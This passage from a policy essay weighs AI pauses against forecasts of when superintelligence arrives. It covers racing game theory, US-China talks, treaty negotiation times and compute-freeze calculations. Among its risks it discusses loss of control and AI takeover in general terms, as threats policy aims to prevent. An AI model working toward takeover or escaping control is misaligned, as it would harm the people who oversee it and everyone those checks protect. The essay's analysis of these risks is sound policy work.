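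*q* − *q*′ < *E*/*L*

One supporter of waiting to pause guessed that a pause would be about ten times as useful once AI could help significantly with safety as it would be before then. If that guess is right, an early pause is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of a later one by more than ten percentage points. If an early pause raises that chance, as Elmore expects, it is worthwhile as long as it does any good.

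A country that pauses alone may get only one chance to do so. Each month the United States waits takes a month off its lead, leaving less for any later pause, except to the extent that its pause also slows China. If every rival pauses too, nobody falls behind, and the pause can last as long as there is political will for it.

In mid-2026, people on the LessWrong forum debated whether a first pause would work as a trial run. Supporters said governments would build the systems needed to pause, and members of the public would see that they could control the technology. They also argued that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, so it would be reckless to make the first attempt when failure could be fatal.

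Sceptics gave Covid as a counterexample. Before 2020, most people presumably agreed that governments might need strict measures in a pandemic, but many turned against such measures after living through them, and opponents have since had years to organise. Supporters replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. This is fair if existing AI stays in use, but the companies and investors who lose money would notice most, and they are well placed to organise against a second pause.

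The risk of a backlash also depends on how the first pause goes. If China caught up during the pause, or if the models turned out to be fairly harmless, opponents could say the pause had achieved nothing. One participant estimated about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

Others doubted that governments need a rehearsal, since the United States had just moved quickly to hold back the release of new models. That speed is only weak evidence that a real pause would be easy, because a company can still use an unreleased model internally to build the next one. An order to stop research would be harder to check than an order to hold back a release, and it would cost companies more.

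Anthropic postponed its next training run some time after OpenAI had paused training, which is a little evidence that one pause doesn't use up the industry's willingness to delay. But both delays were short, and neither company asked its rivals to stop too.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He thought there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, and that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. Amodei now says the models of 2023 were far too limited for that. Karnofsky imagined a series of small advances with pauses between them, which might last for decades.

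He was much less sure about the kind of pause campaigners might actually get. Some countries might refuse to take part, and researchers could move there. Governments might ban large training runs but not better chips and algorithms, which could lead to the burst of progress that Bostrom also fears. People might also decide that supporters of the pause had "cried wolf". Any of these problems with a trial pause could become an argument against trying another.

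Karnofsky therefore put much of his effort into responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies state in advance which capabilities would make them pause unless they had adequate protections. He hoped that people who thought the danger was distant would accept such conditions even if they rejected an immediate pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One commenter asked how much this explained his preference for policies that companies write for themselves. The question is reasonable, although Karnofsky also said that these policies weren't enough and that government rules should almost certainly be stricter.

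### How the expected date changes the choice

If an Automated Coder arrives in 2027, pausing now and pausing when it arrives are almost the same policy. Waiting for that milestone would delay a pause by about a year at most, and governments could easily need that long to write rules and hire inspectors. AI might also pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that this one had arrived. Supporters of either policy should therefore want preparations to begin immediately.

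If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2040 after an 18-month takeoff, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2039. The two sides then disagree about a period of more than twelve years, and what researchers learned during a pause in 2027 would have to remain useful throughout it.

In Gan's scenario, devoting all computing power to safety research for a year halves the risk about four times. Suppose, generously, that research on today's models is just as productive, and that safety knowledge loses half its value every three years (an invented figure) as AI methods change. One year later, the knowledge provides about 3.2 halvings, which cut the risk by about 89%. Twelve years later, it provides only a quarter of a halving, which cuts the risk by 16%. If none of the knowledge is lost, it cuts the risk by about 94% at both points.

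The expected date therefore matters much more to people who think AI methods will keep changing than to people who expect today's safety research to stay useful. If superintelligence is far off, the United States also has time to regain any lead it uses up now. But opponents of a pause would have the same time to organise, and supporters would have the same time to make the idea familiar.

Testing ways to slow AI development makes more sense when superintelligence is further away. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed in August about aggressive pacing, but all of them wanted governments and companies to test moderate versions immediately. The project suggested first requiring companies to devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. Such a test would use up little of the country's lead, and regulators could find out whether companies were passing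 off capability research as safety work. Regulators with twelve years left could run several tests and fix what went wrong, but with only one year left, they might not finish the first test before they needed stricter pacing.

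## How the expected date affects international agreements

Almost everyone who wants a long delay also wants an international agreement, because a country that pauses alone soon loses its lead. Company leaders face the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

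The expected date affects whether rivals want an agreement, whether they can put one in place in time, and how long it has to last. Governments that expect superintelligence in 2030 have a strong reason to negotiate but very little time, while those that expect it in 2040 have enough time but may see no need to negotiate.

### Whether rivals would want a deal

Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty would fail because each country would gain too much by cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

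In the model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. A country that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets a payoff of 1. The other country gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, in which case both countries suffer a loss of *C*.

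A country that races while its rival pauses is more likely to win, but its advantage is smaller when technological uncertainty (σ) is higher. If two countries are evenly matched, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, and to 68% when σ is 0.2.

If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

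where *P* is its chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a country should pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
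| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the top row, both countries race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes that common comparison. It is right about this middle range, because neither country gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping.

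Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about being able to build superintelligence encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty widens the range in which a pause is rational, as the first two rows show. But somebody always wins in their model, so σ really measures how little a lead or a shortcut helps a country to win, not the chance that superintelligence is impossible. It also doesn't measure uncertainty about the date.

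The date may still matter indirectly. People who expect superintelligence in 2028 usually expect a particular route to it, such as automated AI research, so they know what a racing country should do. If superintelligence is 14 years away and needs methods nobody has found, cutting corners today is less likely to decide who wins. A late date would make a pause more attractive, as long as leaders were just as worried about losing control.

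A larger problem is that the trailing country has less reason to pause than the leader. Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should pause once *C* is above 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing, but the rival should join only once *C* is above 3.6. A pause makes the eventual winner more careful without improving the rival's chance of winning.

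Plan A instead offers China an enforced tie. In the model, the trailing country would do better under a deal that gave it an even chance than by racing against a paused leader, no matter how little it feared losing control. The leader would prefer such a tie to an all-out race if *C* were above about 1.7. The terms of a deal could therefore matter as much to China as its view of the danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking that danger more seriously. They point to American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. None of this shows what China's leaders think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls loss of control the less familiar danger of a race and says policymakers need to recognise it. In September, TechRadar reported Trump's view that "whoever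 wins AI, wins". This implies a *W* close to 1, the value that makes a pause hardest to agree on.

### What other racing models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the date directly. In each round of their model, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. AGI arrives at random, and *p* is the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. If each country sticks to one choice until AGI arrives, steady development by both is stable when

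*T* × (1 − *p*) / *p* < *G*

*T*, the temptation to cheat, is what a country expects to gain when AGI arrives if it accelerates alone, minus the harm it expects from the added danger. *G* is how much more the country gains in each round before AGI arrives by staying steady instead of accelerating alone.

Suppose each round lasts a year, and let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, which stays the same until it arrives. The temptation to break a deal is weighted by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 0.19 if the median wait is 4 years and 0.05 if it is 14 years. The temptation therefore counts nearly four times as much with the shorter wait, which makes a deal harder to keep.

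However, this assumes that a country gains more from steady development in the meantime. AI companies compete for customers with every new model, so a country might well gain more by accelerating alone, which would make *G* negative. Countries would then cooperate only if the danger outweighed that gain, and a late expected date makes this harder because the danger counts for less in each round. If *T* is −10 and *G* is −1, steady development is stable with a 4-year median but not with a 14-year one.

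Countries could cooperate over a long period if each threatened to accelerate AI development permanently once the other cheated. When superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat works as long as both countries do better when both proceed steadily than when both accelerate, and each can tell when the other cheats.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are less hopeful that fear will produce restraint. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each spends a larger share on speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try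 to win. A high *C* is therefore not enough to produce restraint when many competitors are racing. But if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, the others should slow down too.

In this model, the race partly determines when AGI arrives, because giving each firm more resources always brings it closer. A forecast of 2030 therefore includes a guess about how hard rivals will compete.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Each firm can race, or it can pace its development to match safety. If the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. If the risk is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and if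 it is high, only pacing is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The simplest version of the model assumes a constant disaster rate whenever AI is ahead of safety. If a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety improves at half the firms' top speed, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5 and racing stops being an equilibrium above 1. If safety instead improves at 90% of top speed, those cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up little by slowing to match it. Investment in safety research can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, as well as reducing the danger directly.

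In this model, the firms also have no reason to slow down while safety is ahead of their AI's capabilities. If capabilities get too far ahead of safety, the firms race again, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. Rivals may therefore be willing to agree to slow down only in the period between these two points. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 and thinks today's AI is safe should expect that period to come later. But the period depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety, and two people who expect superintelligence on the same date can disagree about that.

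Secrecy makes cooperation harder. When the risk is in the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing may survive only if firms don't hide new models for too long. Otherwise, a firm could build up a large lead before its rival noticed. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up shows clearly only in unreleased models, which suggests this problem is real. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't restart, and find that firms with too little trust in each other race until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

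### What Chinese officials have said

Little is publicly known about when China's leaders expect superintelligence, and the available clues conflict. Their limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip suggest they weren't in a desperate hurry early in 2026. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel and colleagues note, though a company's ambitions are weak evidence of what its government expects.

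Beijing dismissed the calls for pacing as fearmongering, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun added that "confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, TechRadar reported. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, and Guo may have been objecting to that description more than to slower development. China might respond differently to a proposal that treated it as an equal.

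Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold talks. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its agenda on 10 November, before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

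Nothing on this agenda would limit how fast either country develops AI. When Trump agreed to the warning channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails. The talks could still build some of the trust and transparency that the models require, and both governments can take part without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

### Whether they could build it in time

Three earlier treaties took widely varying times to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, and START I cut the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

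| Treaty | Formal talks | Entry into force | Date in force if talks began at the end of 2026 and took as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to September 1987 | January 1989 | early 2029 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 to December 1987 | June 1988 | mid-2033 |
| START I | June 1982 to July 1991 | December 1994 | mid-2039 |

An agreement should take effect before AI can automate AI research, so its deadline is earlier than the arrival of superintelligence. If takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, the deadline is mid-2029 for superintelligence at the end of 2030, and mid-2039 for superintelligence at the end of 2040. Only an agreement as fast as the Montreal Protocol would meet the mid-2029 deadline, with a few months to spare, while even one as slow as START I would narrowly meet the mid-2039 deadline.

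These durations reflect politics more than the time needed to write a treaty. The INF talks stopped for more than a year after the Soviet side walked out, then succeeded under a new Soviet leader. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed START I's entry into force after it was signed. If both governments believed superintelligence was four years away, they could probably negotiate much faster than in the 1980s. If only one believed it, the other might use its rival's hurry to demand better terms.

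The Montreal Protocol may also be too optimistic a comparison. Governments had already signed a framework agreement on ozone in 1985, relatively few companies made the chemicals, and countries reported their own production. An agreement on superintelligence would need much more intrusive checks, closer to those of the INF Treaty, under which each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

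Governments could start with fairly simple checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They say that methods of checking chips remotely are at an early stage and that owners could probably get around them, so inspectors would begin with continuing physical access to the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

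In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China build a working inspection system in about a year. That is fast for a field in which barely 50 people work on the technology, though counting chips and sending inspectors depend more on staff and access than on new inventions. Better tools would take longer. Suppose, for illustration, that reliable remote checks need three years of work. If governments started at the end of 2026, the tools would be ready at the end of 2029, half a year too late for a mid-2029 deadline but nine and a half years early for a mid-2039 one.

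An agreement for 2030 would probably rely on cruder checks than one for 2040. Such checks can't show inspectors exactly what a chip is doing, so inspectors have to restrict more of its uses. Scher and colleagues expect finer controls to allow more harmless use of AI with fewer inspections. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 can hope for an agreement that uses these finer controls, provided somebody funds the research on them well before it seems urgent.

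Scher and colleagues also suggest building the agreement in stages, beginning with measures that increase trust and transparency. The warning channel Bessent described would fit the first stage. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist.

### How long it would hold

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades if necessary. Existing AI would stay in use. Their main limits apply to computing power, which they measure in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model:

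- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Researchers could not work on methods that lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

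The training limit is low, at about a quarter of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects. Scher and colleagues want the agreement enforced worldwide because they estimate that a deal between only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

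The proposed agreement covers research as well as chips because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the chip limits. The proposal cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls to a third each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to one chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump, as the transformer did when it delivered the equivalent of about two years of ordinary progress.

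A weaker agreement might freeze computing power and leave research alone. Suppose that without a freeze, the computing power used for the largest training runs grows *a*-fold each year, better algorithms make it go *b* times as far each year, and superintelligence is *T* years away. By then, the two together will have multiplied progress by (*ab*)^*T*. Under a freeze, algorithms have to supply all of it, which takes longer:

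*b*^(*T* + delay) = (*ab*)^*T*

Taking logarithms gives

delay = *T* × ln(*a*) / ln(*b*)

With computing power growing 5-fold a year, a freeze at the end of 2026 would have these effects.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Superintelligence otherwise 4 years away | Superintelligence otherwise 14 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.9 years' delay, to 2036 | 20.5 years' delay, to 2061 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 years' delay, to 2034 | 12.6 years' delay, to 2053 |

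Each year of a freeze delays superintelligence by about 0.6 years, whichever date is right. In the top row, the delay is longer if superintelligence is further away (20.5 years rather than 5.9) because the freeze lasts longer (more than 34 years rather than almost 10). If the freeze ended after just under 10 years and computing power started growing again from the same level, the delay would be about 5.9 years in both cases.

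Most or all of this delay would disappear if chip makers kept producing during the freeze. Even a freeze on chip production might not last 34 years, and Alexander would count on an agreement to hold for only a decade or two.

Each year spent negotiating also reduces the maximum delay to superintelligence by about a year and a half. If superintelligence was otherwise due at the end of 2030, a freeze could delay it by at most 2.8 years if the agreement came into force as quickly as the Montreal Protocol. An agreement that took as long as the INF Treaty would come too late. If superintelligence was otherwise due at the end of 2040, the maximum delay would be about 17 years at the Montreal Protocol's speed and 11 at the INF Treaty's.

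The calculation assumes that every country obeys, that a fixed combination of computing power and algorithms is enough for superintelligence, and that algorithms improve as quickly during the freeze as before it. If a shortage of chips for experiments slowed that improvement, the delay would be longer than the table shows.

Automated research would instead shorten the time the freeze adds. If AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, the annual gain would rise from 3-fold to 9-fold, and the freeze would add half as much time. *AI 2040* assumes that a Superhuman AI Researcher would make algorithms improve 25 times as fast. If that speed-up applied throughout the extra 5.9 years, they would shrink to less than three months. The real speed-up would probably be smaller, because under a freeze the automated researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips with their own experiments.

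A freeze on computing power is most useful if it begins before AI can do much of the research. For someone who expects superintelligence at the end of 2030, AI could reach that stage by mid-2029. After that point, an agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more invasive checks.

The limits on research would also become harder to enforce once AI can do the research itself. Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor AI research partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Inspectors could interview these people and encourage whistleblowers. With AI doing the work, a secret project would need far fewer people, leaving fewer potential witnesses. Governments may be able to rely on this method for more than a decade if superintelligence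 is expected in 2040, but if it is expected in 2030, the method may stop working within months of the agreement coming into force.

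## Deciding without knowing the date

Governments have to decide on a pause before they know whether superintelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2040. Some policy researchers think governments should do most of the same things either way, so the uncertainty matters less than it seems.

### Do good policies depend on the date?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is 100 years away, but he thought the right actions were mostly the same for less extreme differences. He wanted AI companies to assess risks more rigorously and coordinate with each other, governments to start regulating in earnest, and both to have competent people to do this work. David Manheim, another policy researcher, similarly argues that a country facing 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival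 needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven.

Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time, also doubted that better forecasts would help much. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at language and at generating images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but being right didn't help them prepare very much. They couldn't anticipate some of the risks until they had the systems to examine, and they still had to win over people who had ignored the forecasts.

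Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), disagreed. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, he argued that people's plans should change if their expected dates differ by more than a couple of years. He compared AGI arriving before 2030 with AGI arriving after, and said how confident he was in each claim.

| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | an organisation already trying in 2022 (85%) | some governments will have joined the race (80%), and China is more likely to lead (85%) |
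| National governments | their policies won't have strong benefits (70%) | working with them is more promising (65%) |
| Recruitment | senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | general community building (90%) |
| Other priorities | how AI companies govern themselves (75%) | a safety community in China (80%) |

Some of this advice applies only for a limited time. Campos leaned towards not publicising the dangers of AGI if it was coming soon, in case governments joined the race, but only while governments knew little about AGI. The United States and China have since agreed to hold talks on superintelligence. He also warned that large coordination efforts are slow, and that anyone relying on one before 2030 should start within a few years of his writing. By that standard, the AI Futures Project's US–China deal is starting late.

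Three policies show where each side is right. Independent testing of AI models fits Brundage's view. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) calls building it up a "no regret" action, because it would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He says the same about monitoring AI's effects on the economy.

Almost everyone can agree that AI companies should improve their security, but how far they should go depends on when powerful AI arrives. Clark would invest more in security on any timeline. In March 2025, though, he feared that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he thought such modest steps would almost certainly not be enough if it did. Companies might then need security so strict that it made their employees miserable. If powerful AI took much longer, these strict measures would have slowed progress for little benefit, and companies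 might get tired of them and relax them.

An immediate pause fits Campos's view best. If superintelligence is due in 2040, researchers would spend a pause in 2027 studying models much older than the dangerous ones. Brundage wrote that he would change his mind if he saw realistic examples of a reasonable difference in dates leading to very different policies, and this looks like one. But Soares would have reason to want a halt under either date, so the example doesn't apply to everyone.

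People can also disagree about which policies belong on the "no regret" list for reasons unrelated to the date. Clark counts mandatory testing before release among the policies that governments might regret, because it adds friction and could provoke a backlash. Gary Marcus wanted reviews before release because of harms that already existed.

Brundage later revised part of his argument. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published when he left in 2024, he still thought many policies didn't depend much on the exact date. But he had come to think that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent, and he gave the warnings about pandemics before Covid as an example. A forecast may therefore have a large effect on whether a government acts, even if it hardly changes what the government should do.

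### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree about AI timelines, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of picking a side. Anyone who is confident in a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to have better judgment on the question. Individual experts also tend to have wide distributions. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier.

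Disagreement is better evidence of uncertainty when everyone has seen the same facts. Many of the forecasts Ord compares date from 2023, and he wrote before METR's study of Anthropic. Someone who finds that study convincing has good reason to give older forecasts less weight. But the study still leaves a lot of uncertainty, as the wide range in Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast shows.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to think that uncertainty lets them believe whichever date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is more likely. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. It probably won't until AI is already transforming the world, and governments would then have time only for crude, last-minute measures.

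Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival. People who already work on AI safety may be preparing too little for late arrival, by neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord himself hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because AGI might be too close, and is glad he wrote it anyway. He thinks a new book would need about five years to have much effect, and sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving before then, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

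That figure depends heavily on the forecast. Transformative AI would have about a 61% chance of arriving within five years on the illustrative curve with a median of 2030, and about a 10% chance on the curve of the same width with a median of 2040. A five-year project would therefore keep about 39% of its value for someone who holds the earlier forecast and 90% for someone who holds the later one. The person with the earlier forecast should still choose it over a project with immediate results if completing it would achieve more than about two and a half times as much.

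If superintelligence arrives late, the world may also have changed a great deal by then. Ord suggests that by 2035 China may have its own advanced chip industry, a market crash may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, and high unemployment may have made voters far more willing to regulate AI. People who take that possibility seriously should rely less on plans built around today's companies and politicians. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for nine years. This leaves campaigners for a pause with a difficult choice, because the claims most likely to make policymakers feel the urgency Brundage describes would also damage the campaigners' credibility most if superintelligence came late.

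Readers raised several objections online. One said most people should still focus on early arrival, partly because work aimed at it usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while plans for late arrival are less useful if it comes soon. Another replied that plans for early arrival can do harm. AI companies have justified building powerful AI themselves on the grounds that it is coming anyway, and their work may make it arrive sooner.

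A third reader doubted that people in AI safety are preparing enough for early arrival, because so few of them work on delaying it. He argued that if time is short, alignment research is less likely to finish, and many research projects on AI's other problems have no plan for solving them in time. This seriously challenges Ord's view of the community's mix of work, because working on early arrival could mean hurrying to align the first superintelligence or trying to postpone it, and a community could do much of one while neglecting the other.

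### How much an action helps on each timeline

People who think superintelligence could arrive at any point in a wide range of dates need to know two things to divide their efforts: how likely each timeline is, and how much good they could do on it, which Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor call *leverage* in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). A timeline deserves attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage.

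Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and another thinks the chance is 6%. For the first person, early arrival matters as much as all later dates combined if an action would do equal good in both cases. For the second, early arrival matters that much only if the action would do about 16 times as much good in that case (0.94/0.06). High leverage can justify working on an unlikely date, but a 16-fold difference is a lot to require.

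In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists reasons to think leverage is higher if AI arrives early. Fewer people will have had the chance to work on the problem, so each one matters more. The world will still look much like today's, so their plans are more likely to fit it. Switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is also easier than the reverse.

But some work takes years whatever anyone does. Delaney's examples are international agreements, which may need many steps in sequence, and movements that grow exponentially. Many people in AI safety are also near the start of their careers and will have more influence later. MacAskill and Taylor add that the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources in 2035 would be about two to six times what they were in 2027. However, governments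 and other donors would probably also be spending more by then, so each extra dollar might achieve less.

How dangerous someone thinks AI is can lead them to focus on either early or late arrival. Delaney points out that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger may come from unusually early arrival, which is a reason to concentrate on that case. If catastrophe is very likely, the best hope may be that AI arrives late, and people might do more good by preparing for that. A pessimist could also try to delay AI, which would be worth most to someone who expects it early and thinks early arrival would go very badly.

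MacAskill and Taylor also ask how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, because reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth more if the future it protects is better. They estimate the chance of reaching a near-best future, given no takeover, in three scenarios, each with AI research fully automated by the end of a different year.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
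|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both think 2035 would be the best of these dates for automation to arrive. They think a small group would be more likely to seize power if it came in 2027, and China would be more likely to lead if it came in 2045. Leaving aside how likely each date is, these figures imply that someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by about 30–50% more if automation came then than if it came in 2035. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they lean towards focusing on dates more than ten years away.

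The numbers are very rough. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. Their estimates differ by a factor of three to five in every row, which is much more than the difference between the years. (Taylor's inputs for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, though this doesn't change the order.)

The table doesn't support an eight-year pause. MacAskill and Taylor think 2035 would be better than 2027 partly because a later date suggests that AI is harder to improve, so takeoff would be slower. A pause wouldn't make AI harder to improve. If chips kept getting better during the pause, takeoff could be faster in 2035 than it would have been in 2027.

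Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates slightly stronger, and suggests that the community perhaps plan around the 30th percentile of its forecast. For the two illustrative forecasters, that percentile falls in mid-2029 and early 2036. Each would plan for a date earlier than their median, but the two dates would still be more than six years apart.

### What different chances justify

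In the discussion of Brundage's post, one commenter pointed out that if something is useful only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that justifies spending twice as much on it. Brundage accepted that very expensive projects could be an exception to his argument. Cost explains much of his disagreement with Campos, because the more a measure costs, the higher the probability needed to justify it.

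An invented example shows how this works. Suppose two measures each avert a separate loss of 100 if superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030, and do no good if it arrives later. Preparation, such as hiring inspectors and testing ways to check chips, costs 2. An immediate pause costs 30. A measure is worthwhile if

chance of arrival by 2030 > cost / loss averted

Preparation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of early arrival is above 2%, and the pause is worthwhile if it is above 30%. Someone who puts the chance at 6% should prepare but not pause, while someone who puts it at 50% should do both.

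For curves as wide as those two forecasters', a 30% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 corresponds to a median in early 2033, and a 2% chance to a median in late 2047. Everyone with a median between those dates should prepare but not pause, so two people in that range would agree on both policies even if their medians were 14 years apart. Two people with medians of 2032 and 2034 would agree about preparing but disagree about pausing.

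The other numbers in the example matter just as much. If the pause averted only half of the loss, it would be worthwhile only at a 60% chance or higher, so neither person should want it. If the loss were 1,000, a 3% chance would be enough, and both should want it. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 can therefore support an immediate pause if they think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, and someone who expects it in 2030 can oppose a pause they think would achieve little.

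### Low-regret policies

The Institute for Progress (IFP) uses similar reasoning in its list of 23 preparatory measures. It wants policies that focus on serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have some benefit even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. They should not penalise the more careful companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. The measures include building a data centre whose uses outsiders could fully verify, and working with China on guidelines for rapid AI progress. IFP also fears that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres.

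Some people would have more reason than others to regret these measures. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which may backfire if superintelligence arrives late. It also wants more electricity and easier construction for data centres, and Clark puts chip factories and power plants on his "no regret" list. Someone who thinks computing power brings dangerous AI closer could regret both proposals. The case for low regret is much stronger for government expertise and research on inspection, because they are useful both to people who want to slow AI down and to people who only want to know whether they should.

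### Commitments that wait for evidence

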